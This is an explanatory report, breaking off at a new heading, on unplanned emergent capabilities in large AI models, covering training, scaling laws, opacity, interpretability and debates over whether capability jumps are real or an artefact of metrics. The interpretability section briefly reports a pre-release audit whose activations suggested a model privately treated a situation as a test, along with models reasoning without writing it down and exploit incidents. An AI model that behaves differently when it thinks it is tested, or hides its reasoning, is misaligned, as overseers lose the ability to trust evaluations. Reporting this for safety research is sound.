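# Unpredictable emergent capabilities in opaque AI models, and how research that seeks them is justified

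## How large models are trained and why they are called opaque

A large AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. Its developers choose an architecture (the general layout of the computation), training data and a training objective. They then train the model, which can take months, and test the finished model to find out what it can do.

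In this report, a capability is a kind of task that a model can perform reliably when prompted properly. Researchers call a capability emergent when it arises from training without anyone having built it in, though some reserve the word for capabilities that also appear suddenly. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, observed that creators and users "routinely discover" capabilities of a model years after its training, including harmful ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) uses that passage to ask what research into the insides of models is for.

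### What developers choose and what training settles

Large AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe how a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Its output then goes to other neurons. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the numbers that training can adjust, and a large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, their connections and their activation function, but not the values of the weights. It therefore defines an enormous family of possible functions, and training picks one of them.

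Training requires a measure of the model's error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a short word or part of a word. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69; at 1 per cent, it is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the text.

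Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, and a network with one weight can show how. Suppose the network predicts y by multiplying x by a weight w, and the data contain one example, x = 2 and y = 6. With a starting weight of 1, the prediction is 2, which is off by 4. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. One more step brings w to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3.

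A full network applies the same rule to every weight at once:

w_i (new) = w_i (old) − ε · g_i

Here ε is the learning rate and g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. As Stein and Raidl point out, that slope depends on the current values of all the other weights, so each adjustment affects every later one. In the toy case anyone can see beforehand that the weight will end up near 3, but with billions of weights nobody can foresee where they will end up, and nobody chooses their individual values.

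Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and its only objective is to predict the next token. Developers don't specifically train it to translate or do arithmetic at this stage. But a model can predict what follows "17 × 24 =" well only if it arrives at 408, and gradient descent tends to strengthen whatever internal procedure lowers the loss on such text. Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but training again determines how the model earns a high score.

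Developers choose the architecture, the data, the objective and settings such as the learning rate and how the random starting weights are drawn. Even these choices are not entirely deliberate, since practitioners often guess a setting and then correct it by trial and error, as Stein and Raidl note. Training produces the weights, and with them nearly everything a user would recognise as the model's behaviour.

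### What a scaling law forecasts

Before a large training run, developers can forecast its final loss fairly well. They train a series of smaller models, plot the loss of each against the computing power that went into it, and fit a curve. The fitted formula is a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss and C the amount of computation. E is a floor that no amount of computation can lower, because the next word of a text is never wholly predictable. The constants a and b come from the fit. That leaves aC^(−b) as the reducible part of the loss, and b governs how fast it shrinks.

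If b is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which reduces it by about 11 per cent. A hundred times the computation reduces it by about 21 per cent. Halving it would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computation. The gains are small and expensive but regular, and that regularity is part of why a company is willing to pay for a larger run.

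The forecast does not directly predict performance on any particular task, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a larger model goes from hopeless to nearly perfect on those tokens, with its loss on them falling from 3 to almost 0. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, too little to notice on the curve, and slightly better punctuation could produce the same change. Predicting what a model can do from its forecast loss therefore requires further assumptions about how the two are related.

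### Opacity and secrecy

Large models are opaque, which makes it hard to find out what they can do by looking inside them instead of forecasting. Philosophers first worked out the idea of opacity for computer simulations of things like weather and colliding galaxies. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. What counts as relevant can vary, since one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

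Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone if it is impossible, given that person's nature, to know all the relevant elements. On this view, simulations qualify because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Language models qualify by a wide margin. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight in use. If a model uses 100 billion weights, a person checking one operation per second would need over six thousand years to check the operations for one token.

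Essential opacity is relative to the limits of the knower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), it therefore affects every agent with the same nature, and more time or better schooling will not remove it. San Pedro, however, argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Ordinary opacity can disappear entirely as a person learns more, while essential opacity can shrink only to a minimum set by the person's capacities.

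Counting steps does not capture everything that troubles people about opaque systems. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who remarked that if a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of computer tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A complete record of a language model's arithmetic would be similarly hard to interpret. Beisbart (2021) finds Humphreys' account inadequate and treats opacity more broadly, as a disposition to resist attempts to know and understand. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, also take up a wider characterisation, which the philosopher Eric Winsberg gave for climate models, whose makers do not always understand which features account for a model's successes and failures. This wider sense fits the situation of AI developers better,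 because they want to know why a model can do one thing and fails at another, and seldom want to check its individual calculations.

People have also encountered this kind of opacity outside computing. According to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), "sympathy" was for a very long time the name for cosmic and psychological mechanisms whose beginning and end people could observe, but not the process in between.

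Models can also be opaque because they are secret, a problem that access would solve. Doboszewski and Elder cite Jenna Burrell's list of the sources of opacity, which includes corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Large AI models are often both complex and secret, since many companies do not release the weights. Some developers do publish their weights, but anyone who downloads them has the same billions of uninterpreted numbers as the people who trained the model.

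### Opaque outputs and opaque learning

A finished model and its training are opaque in different ways. Prediction opacity, as Stein and Raidl call it, means that nobody knows which patterns in the world the trained function has encoded, and therefore why it gives the outputs it does. Learning opacity means that people do not understand how training changes the weights over time and produces what the model learns. Most research on explaining AI has dealt with outputs, but learning opacity is at least as important for unplanned capabilities, because a capability that nobody built in must have formed during training.

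Researchers have observed several training phenomena that the standard view of optimisation gave them no reason to expect. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but begins to handle new examples correctly only much later, after a long period with no visible progress. In benign overfitting, a network fits even the errors in its training data and still performs well on new data, although textbook statistics would predict poor results.

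Learning opacity is odd because, unlike a meteorologist, who has imperfect measurements of the atmosphere and an approximate model of it, someone who trains a network has an exact description of the process in the code, the data, the settings and the starting weights. Yet Stein and Raidl find that experts often cannot anticipate even the broad character of a training run before running it. They trace this to features training shares with complex systems in nature, namely feedback among weights and sensitivity to starting conditions and data. Because no tractable theory of the fine-grained changes exists for realistic networks, researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference.

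Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is "not a matter of lack of access or cognitive limitation", and that part of it may be irreducible because the features that cause it also let networks learn. If so, it differs from Humphreys' essential opacity, which depends entirely on the knower's limits. This contrast seems overdrawn, because Stein and Raidl take understanding to be the ability to recognise the characteristic consequences of a set-up without calculating them exactly, and that ability surely depends on the knower. Their case for irreducibility also rests on an analogy with natural systems and on experiments that mostly involved image classifiers. They consider only supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer. Pretraining fits that description well enough, as the next token serves as the answer. Reinforcement learning fits it less well, and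 its feedback is stronger because the model's own attempts become material for further training.

To make progress, they suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which means describing the system by a few summary quantities and ignoring the detail. Ecologists do this when they write equations for whole populations of predators and prey without following individual hunts. A scaling law is arguably a similar success, since it describes a smooth regularity in a system's total loss even though nobody can follow the individual weights. It is harder to tell whether particular capabilities have coarse regularities of their own.

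Humphreys later extended his account to neural networks with the idea of representational opacity, a term that goes back at least to Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*. As Ratti (2026) reconstructs it in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the idea covers both how a network builds its internal representations and what those representations are about. In an ordinary scientific model, most elements stand for something, such as a variable for temperature or a parameter for birth rate. A network's representations are typically distributed, so that many neurons together represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many features. They are also implicit, meaning that a person must make a further inference to work out what they refer to, and often nobody knows how to make it. In Ratti's example,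 colleagues can follow and criticise a psychiatrist's choice of cortical thickness as a variable to extract from brain scans, but the variables a network constructs from the same scans may not correspond to anything psychiatry has a word for.

Ratti connects this with what he calls epistemic control, which has two conditions. Tracking holds when a scientific tool responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and tracing holds when at least some scientists can follow how the tool arrives at its result. A network that sorts tumour images by non-medical information left in the picture fails the tracking condition, and its users may not notice for some time because its accuracy looks excellent.

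Humphreys concluded pessimistically that such systems push human beings out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks this goes too far, because opacity hinders some scientific aims, such as explaining a mechanism, more than others, such as sorting cases into classes. The internal representations are also only one part of a system that people shape throughout, for instance when they decide what makes a data set representative or whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. This fairly corrects the idea that the machine's point of view is wholly alien, but it is less convincing for unplanned capabilities. The choices Ratti lists are all ones developers already control, and a developer can make every one of them carefully and still not know what the weights will contain.

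### What researchers can now read inside models

Interpretability research tries to reduce opacity by studying what happens inside trained models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its work, introduces the field by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". That is still true of whole models, but researchers can now interpret much more of their internals than they could a few years ago.

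Much of the recent progress concerns activations, the numbers that neurons produce while the model processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy receives an activation from the model under study and describes it in ordinary language. The other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Since training rewards accurate rebuilding, the description has to carry real information. Anthropic used the method when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the activations suggested that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its written output contained no hint of this.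 The researchers corroborated these findings by independent methods. This was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the two copies could in principle settle on wording that allows accurate rebuilding but misleads a human reader.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, before it produces any output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that discards noisy groups of activations and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

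There is good reason for such caution. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Several influential methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

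Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of space. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the field misread this evidence, and that the tangles came mostly from faults in early architectures and looked worse because the tools were weak. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the old image model InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them are. If this holds generally, it undercuts the claim that networks' representations are irretrievably distributed. However, Cammarata offers it as a working hypothesis,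 and testingthewaters points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques carry over to commercial models with unpublished architectures. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't explain how billions of them combine to write a working program.

Two leading interpretability teams have stopped making a complete explanation of models their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could work on directly and measure progress on. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic over the preceding year. The Anthropic team had aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. A complete account has proved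 difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's other reasons concern urgency. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models did. There have also been real incidents, including cyber exploits against actual people and systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape future models, as Elhage and colleagues had hoped in 2021. This is harder because tools that read activations need a model that is at least partly trained. They can help researchers find an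 unplanned capability sooner, but only after training has begun to form it in the weights.

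## What counts as an emergent capability

Researchers broadly agree that training gives models capabilities that nobody explicitly programmed, but they disagree about which of these to call emergent. Some definitions include unpredictability, which makes "emergent capabilities are unpredictable" true by definition. Under others, the claim could be false. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term to George Henry Lewes in 1877 and find that people who study language models still have no agreed definition.

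### The rival definitions

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They describe the history of AI as one in which programmers specified less and less. With machine learning, programmers no longer specified how to do a task, because an algorithm inferred the method from examples. With deep learning, they also stopped specifying the features the method relied on, such as patterns to look for in an image. Then GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, could take up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and OpenAI had neither trained the model specifically for it nor expected it. The definition doesn't require surprise, however,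 so a capability that everyone expected would still count as emergent if nobody had explicitly constructed it.

A second tradition comes from physics. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", which Berti and colleagues quote, Philip Anderson argued that nobody can understand large collections of particles by extrapolating from a few, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Steinhardt applied this idea to AI in 2021, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He thought the wording of Bommasani and colleagues better described self-organisation, and reserved "emergence" for qualitative changes in behaviour that come from varying a quantity, as when ice melts on heating. In his view, the change often happens quickly at some threshold, but it need not.

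In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call a capability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They add that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They look for performance that stays near random guessing as training computation increases, then rises well above it past some scale. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its makers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters, without the changes GPT-3's makers had suggested.

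A capability can meet one half of this definition without meeting the other. If small models score at chance, their scores give no trend to extend, but researchers might still be able to predict the capability from some other measurement of those models. Critics have also argued that some of the jumps result from the scoring rule. Whether a capability counts as emergent also depends on which models people have built. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, imagines a world with only large models, which had every capability from the start. Nobody in that world could call a capability emergent in this sense, although training would have produced it in the same way. He also reports that Du and colleagues use loss instead of size, defining an emergent capability as one found only in models whose pretraining loss is low enough.

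Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, compare a system with its parts instead of small models with large ones. They define emergent behaviours as system-level behaviours that are "hard to predict from the dynamics of lower level subcomponents". Chemists know a great deal about a single water molecule, but it is difficult to predict waves from that knowledge. Similarly, it is easy to calculate what one artificial neuron will do with a given input, but this is little help in predicting that the whole network will write summaries.

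In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) separates several meanings of "hard to predict". Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole from the parts and their interactions alone. Historical prediction means that somebody foresaw the property before its discovery. Dynamical prediction fails in chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow large. The distinction matters for cases like superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, which theorists explained from the behaviour of electrons only once they had the experimental results. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and regards surprise as subjective because it varies from person to person.

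Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, tries to define emergence without referring to a human predictor. He considers a system of small parts and a rule that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and seeing whether the state appears.

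His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. Three live cells in a row switch between a horizontal and a vertical line for ever, so anyone can tell without simulation that a row that starts horizontal will be horizontal after a million steps. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino behaves quite differently. It spreads irregularly and throws off debris and small travelling shapes, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

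The network with a single weight, whose training took it from 1 to 2.6 and then 2.92, falls on the predictable side. Its weight after n steps is

w(n) = 3 − 2 × 0.2^n

which gives the thousandth value without the 999 before it. Nobody has such a formula for a network with billions of weights. If none exists, the capabilities that come out of its training are weakly emergent. For Bedau, what counts is whether a shortcut exists, whether or not anyone has found it, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

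The most demanding definition comes from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which counts a property as emergent only if it comes with a new, simpler, higher-level description that still predicts what the system does. For example, engineers can predict how a fluid flows from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, without tracking individual molecules. For a language model, this means finding a small set of internal variables that explain the capability without reference to individual weights. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and that appeared to form an internal picture of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are unsure whether it qualifies, because a later study described this picture as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they think the evidence that the model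 relied on the picture is weak.

| Definition of emergence | Is surprise required? | Is suddenness required? |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues: induced, not constructed | No | No |
| Anderson and Steinhardt: qualitative change from a change in quantity | No | No, though it is common |
| Wei and colleagues: absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes, for anyone extrapolating from smaller models | Not in the wording, but yes in the curves they look for |
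| Holtzman and colleagues: hard to predict from the parts | Yes, for anyone reasoning from the parts | No |
| Bedau: derivable only by simulation | No | No |
| Krakauer and colleagues: a new, simpler higher-level description | No | No |

The popular picture of a capability that leaps up without warning therefore fits only one of these definitions.

### Copying, melting ice and "TL;DR"

A model that summarises news articles has to be able to copy words from them, because the articles will contain names that were not in its training data. Holtzman and colleagues recount that See and colleagues built a copying mechanism into their 2017 pointer-generator network, which chose, word by word, between producing a word from its vocabulary and repeating one from the article. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have no such mechanism, but they still copied after being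 trained to predict text. Their designers let the computation at each position draw on every earlier position and dropped the step-by-step processing of older networks, mainly so that training would run efficiently on parallel hardware.

Copying is emergent in a transformer but not in a pointer-generator network under the definition of Bommasani and colleagues. Emergence on this definition depends on how a particular system acquired a capability, so no list of capabilities could settle which ones are emergent. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because See and colleagues built the means of copying into their network but training still determined when the network used it. Wei and colleagues would probably not count copying as emergent at all, because quite small transformers can do it.

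Elhage and colleagues later identified the attention heads that do the copying in transformers. Attention heads are the components that select which earlier positions to draw on. Others, called induction heads, continue patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. They seem to be responsible for in-context learning. Such discoveries make copying easier to predict from the parts, which weakens the case for calling it emergent in the sense of Holtzman and colleagues. The case grows stronger under Krakauer and colleagues' definition, because an induction head is the kind of higher-level component that definition requires. This explanation of copying is also incomplete. Holtzman and colleagues say that copying arises directly from the transformer architecture, but they note that researchers also observed it in LSTMs, an older type of network.

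Steinhardt counts the melting of ice as emergence because it is sudden, even though nobody finds it surprising. If emergence instead means failed extrapolation, whether melting is emergent depends on what the observer has already seen. Someone who had only measured ice between −30 and −5 °C would see small changes in its density and stiffness and have no reason to expect water, so melting would be emergent for them. It would not be emergent for an observer who had watched ice melt once and could predict the temperature at which it melts. The same applies to language models, because once one laboratory has seen a capability appear at a certain scale, its competitors can expect it there too.

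Whether a change is sudden can also depend on how it is brought about. Water's density drops abruptly when it boils in a kettle, but at pressures above roughly 218 atmospheres, heating can take water from a liquid to a gas-like state without a jump in density. McKenzie concludes that liquid and gas differ only in degree, and that a discontinuity does not always mark something qualitatively new. Krakauer and colleagues are wary of comparing this with models, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a model combines huge numbers of interdependent parameters and words. They also point out that a program may fail until its last piece is in place and then suddenly work, and that this is not a reason to call the improvement emergent.

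The third case is a capability that the training data plainly teach. Internet users often write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief summary of a long post. People who examined the output of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, discovered that it would write a summary if they put those letters after an article. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that any benchmark could have revealed this, since someone first had to notice the pattern in the model's text. Nobody constructed the capability, so Bommasani and colleagues would call it emergent. Krakauer and colleagues would be reluctant, because they think the word hardly applies to behaviour that extensive training has "programmed". They also consider claims of emergence weaker the more of the world language already describes. Havlík reports an opposing definition, from those Rogers and Luccioni collected, on which a property is emergent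 precisely because the model learned it from its pretraining data.

The objection that a model learned a capability from its training data is more useful after the capability is discovered than before. Training text contains an enormous number of patterns, and models learn only some of them. Novels keep their characters and events consistent over hundreds of pages, yet Holtzman and colleagues noted in 2023 that models could not properly do this in very long documents. Many large translation models also sometimes returned an empty translation, though nothing in their data appeared to teach this. So nobody could have learned which capabilities to expect by reading the data, even all of it.

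### Whether emergence is real or in the eye of the observer

Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that its parts and their interactions cannot account for, even in principle. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), weak emergence is the ordinary scientific sense of the term and requires no new forces. The dispute about neural networks is mostly over whether weak emergence is a fact about the networks or about the people studying them.

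Havlík, a philosopher who describes the making of such networks as "creation without understanding", thinks emergence is a fact about the networks. A model's capability to recognise cats is spread across its weights and belongs to no single neuron or layer. Networks are also non-linear, so their outputs are not simple weighted sums of their inputs. Without non-linearity, all the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could not learn complicated patterns. Non-linearity also makes training very sensitive to small changes. In an experiment by Summers and Dinneen that Havlík cites, changing one starting weight by about 10^(−10) could have as much effect as drawing all the starting weights afresh. Havlík infers that capabilities cannot be derived analytically from neurons, or neurons from capabilities, and borrows Bedau's idea that one has to let the process run. In his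 view, surprise and jumps in a curve accompany emergence, and a definition based on them misses what happens inside the network.

The legal scholar Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, accepts that a network's capacity to predict is weakly emergent, but stresses that it is reducible. Each layer's output sets the next layer's input, so the numbers in the model and the rules for combining them determine everything it does. Similarly, a house gives shelter that a single brick can't, without any additional force. Her concern is partly practical, because she thinks talk of emergence encourages people to credit AI with a mind of its own and draws attention away from the humans whose decisions the law should examine.

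Kim and Havlík agree more than they first appear to, since both treat a trained network as deterministic apart from deliberate randomness and practical irregularities in the hardware. Kim goes too far in moving from the claim that the parts determine a capability to the claim that they exhaustively explain it. The rules of the Game of Life determine everything the R pentomino does, but people who knew the rules still did not know whether it would grow for ever. Havlík also goes too far when he infers from the lack of a known analytical route that none exists. Patterns in the Game of Life can form a universal computer, which proves that no general method can predict the fate of every pattern, but nobody has offered a comparable proof for the capabilities of trained language models. The sensitivity experiment does not provide one, because a capability may be much less sensitive than the weights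 that produce it. Loss does seem to be less sensitive, given the finding by Kaplan and colleagues, which Havlík himself cites, that performance depends strongly on a model's scale and only weakly on its shape.

According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics such as Wilson (2013) also object that Bedau's definition must be about knowledge, whatever he intended, because it is built on what people can derive. The paper offers a metaphysical reading in reply. Bedau can answer that a shortcut either exists or does not, regardless of who knows it. That seems right, but it means that nobody can yet establish emergence in neural networks.

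Krakauer and colleagues regard emergence as real and important in nature, but object to using the word for whatever surprises an observer. Used that way, it would be little more than a label for ignorance, and a capability would stop being emergent as soon as someone understood it. They find the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models provocative but incomplete, because nobody has conclusively shown that the capabilities are new and general, that they do not rest on memorised text, or that smaller models lack them. This standard is reasonable for a scientific claim about a model's internal organisation. It is a poor way to pick out capabilities for study, though, because researchers understand so little of what happens inside large models that most cases would remain undecided.

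In this report, an emergent capability is one that arises from training without anyone having built it in, which is close to how Bommasani and colleagues use the term. Building in includes writing a special mechanism, as See and colleagues did for copying, and training a model on a task in order to teach it that task. Chess is therefore an emergent capability in a model that picks it up from general web text, but not in one that learns it from games its developers selected for that purpose, even though nobody wrote that model's strategy. Some cases fall in between, such as when developers train a model on mathematics and hope, without any particular task in mind, that it will reason better elsewhere.

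This sense is broad enough to include a language model's grammar, which is no longer surprising. It is useful because it leaves open whether a capability appears suddenly and whether anyone could have forecast it, so researchers can find out by measurement. Much of the research on sudden jumps uses the narrower sense of Wei and colleagues, so its results cover only some of the capabilities that training produces without anyone planning them.

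## Do sudden jumps come from the model or from the measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When researchers plot a benchmark score against model size, the curve sometimes stays flat over a long series of models and then rises sharply. Wei and colleagues based their definition of emergence on such curves. Critics replied that the jump comes from the scoring rule and that the models improve gradually. The dispute has since shifted, mostly because researchers began training the same model many times instead of once.

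### The first curves

The best-known curve of accuracy against model size comes from arithmetic tests of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the tests. Each prompt contained a few solved sums and a new one to complete, such as 9923 plus 617. Accuracy jumped between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest. According to *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest model scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition, 80.4 per cent on three-digit, 25.5 per cent on four-digit and 9.3 per cent on five-digit.

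Wei and colleagues compared several model families on tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. One task combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's accuracy on it stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations in training). LaMDA, a Google model family, needed 68 billion parameters. Only the largest GPT-3 model could do four- and five-digit sums. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

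The size at which a capability appeared varied between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this.

They also raised an objection that critics later made. If a benchmark gives credit only for a perfect answer, small steady gains can stay invisible for a long time and then seem to arrive all at once. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling with size among small models, even though their scores had not moved. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

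### The case against the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a general argument:

1. As models grow, their chance of getting each single token right rises smoothly.
2. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right.
3. Such a rule turns a smooth rise per token into a steep rise per answer.
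4. So the jump belongs to the measure, and the models have changed only gradually.

The third step is simple mathematics. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, then its chance of getting all n tokens right is

exact match = p^n

The table applies this to a ten-token answer. Each row stands for a larger model.

| Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
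|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall steadily, roughly halving at each step, but the share of perfect answers goes from almost nothing to a clear majority. On a two-token answer, the same four models would score 36, 64, 81 and 90 per cent, which would not look like a jump. This effect of answer length fits GPT-3's results, in which longer sums needed larger models.

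Small tests exaggerate the effect. The first model in the table gets six answers in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero more often than not. A reader would conclude that the model cannot do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same model answers in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

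They admit that the assumption of independent errors is false. This matters because if a model always got all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its exact-match score would equal its per-token accuracy, with no distortion. But in their data, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula requires, so the assumption is close enough for these sums.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-Bench's creators had proposed two indicators, linearity for steady growth and breakthroughness for jumps. Breakthroughness divides the gain from worst score to best by the typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). A family that scores 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 gets 50/10 = 5, while one that scores 2, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 50 gets 48/1 = 48. Using this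 measure, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases in a list of emergent capabilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

Without a baseline, the 92 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, since two very common scoring rules would account for most cases of anything. Schaeffer and colleagues provided stronger evidence by deliberately producing jumps in small image networks, in which nobody had reported sudden capabilities. One network kept improving at classifying single handwritten digits as it grew, but its performance seemed to jump when they gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

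The first premise is the weak point. A smooth average loss can hide an abrupt change on any one task, so researchers have to show for each task that per-token performance improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this for some arithmetic tasks, and they say explicitly that large models may still have emergent capabilities. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments don't support a claim that strong, and Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

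### Jumps that survive a smoother score

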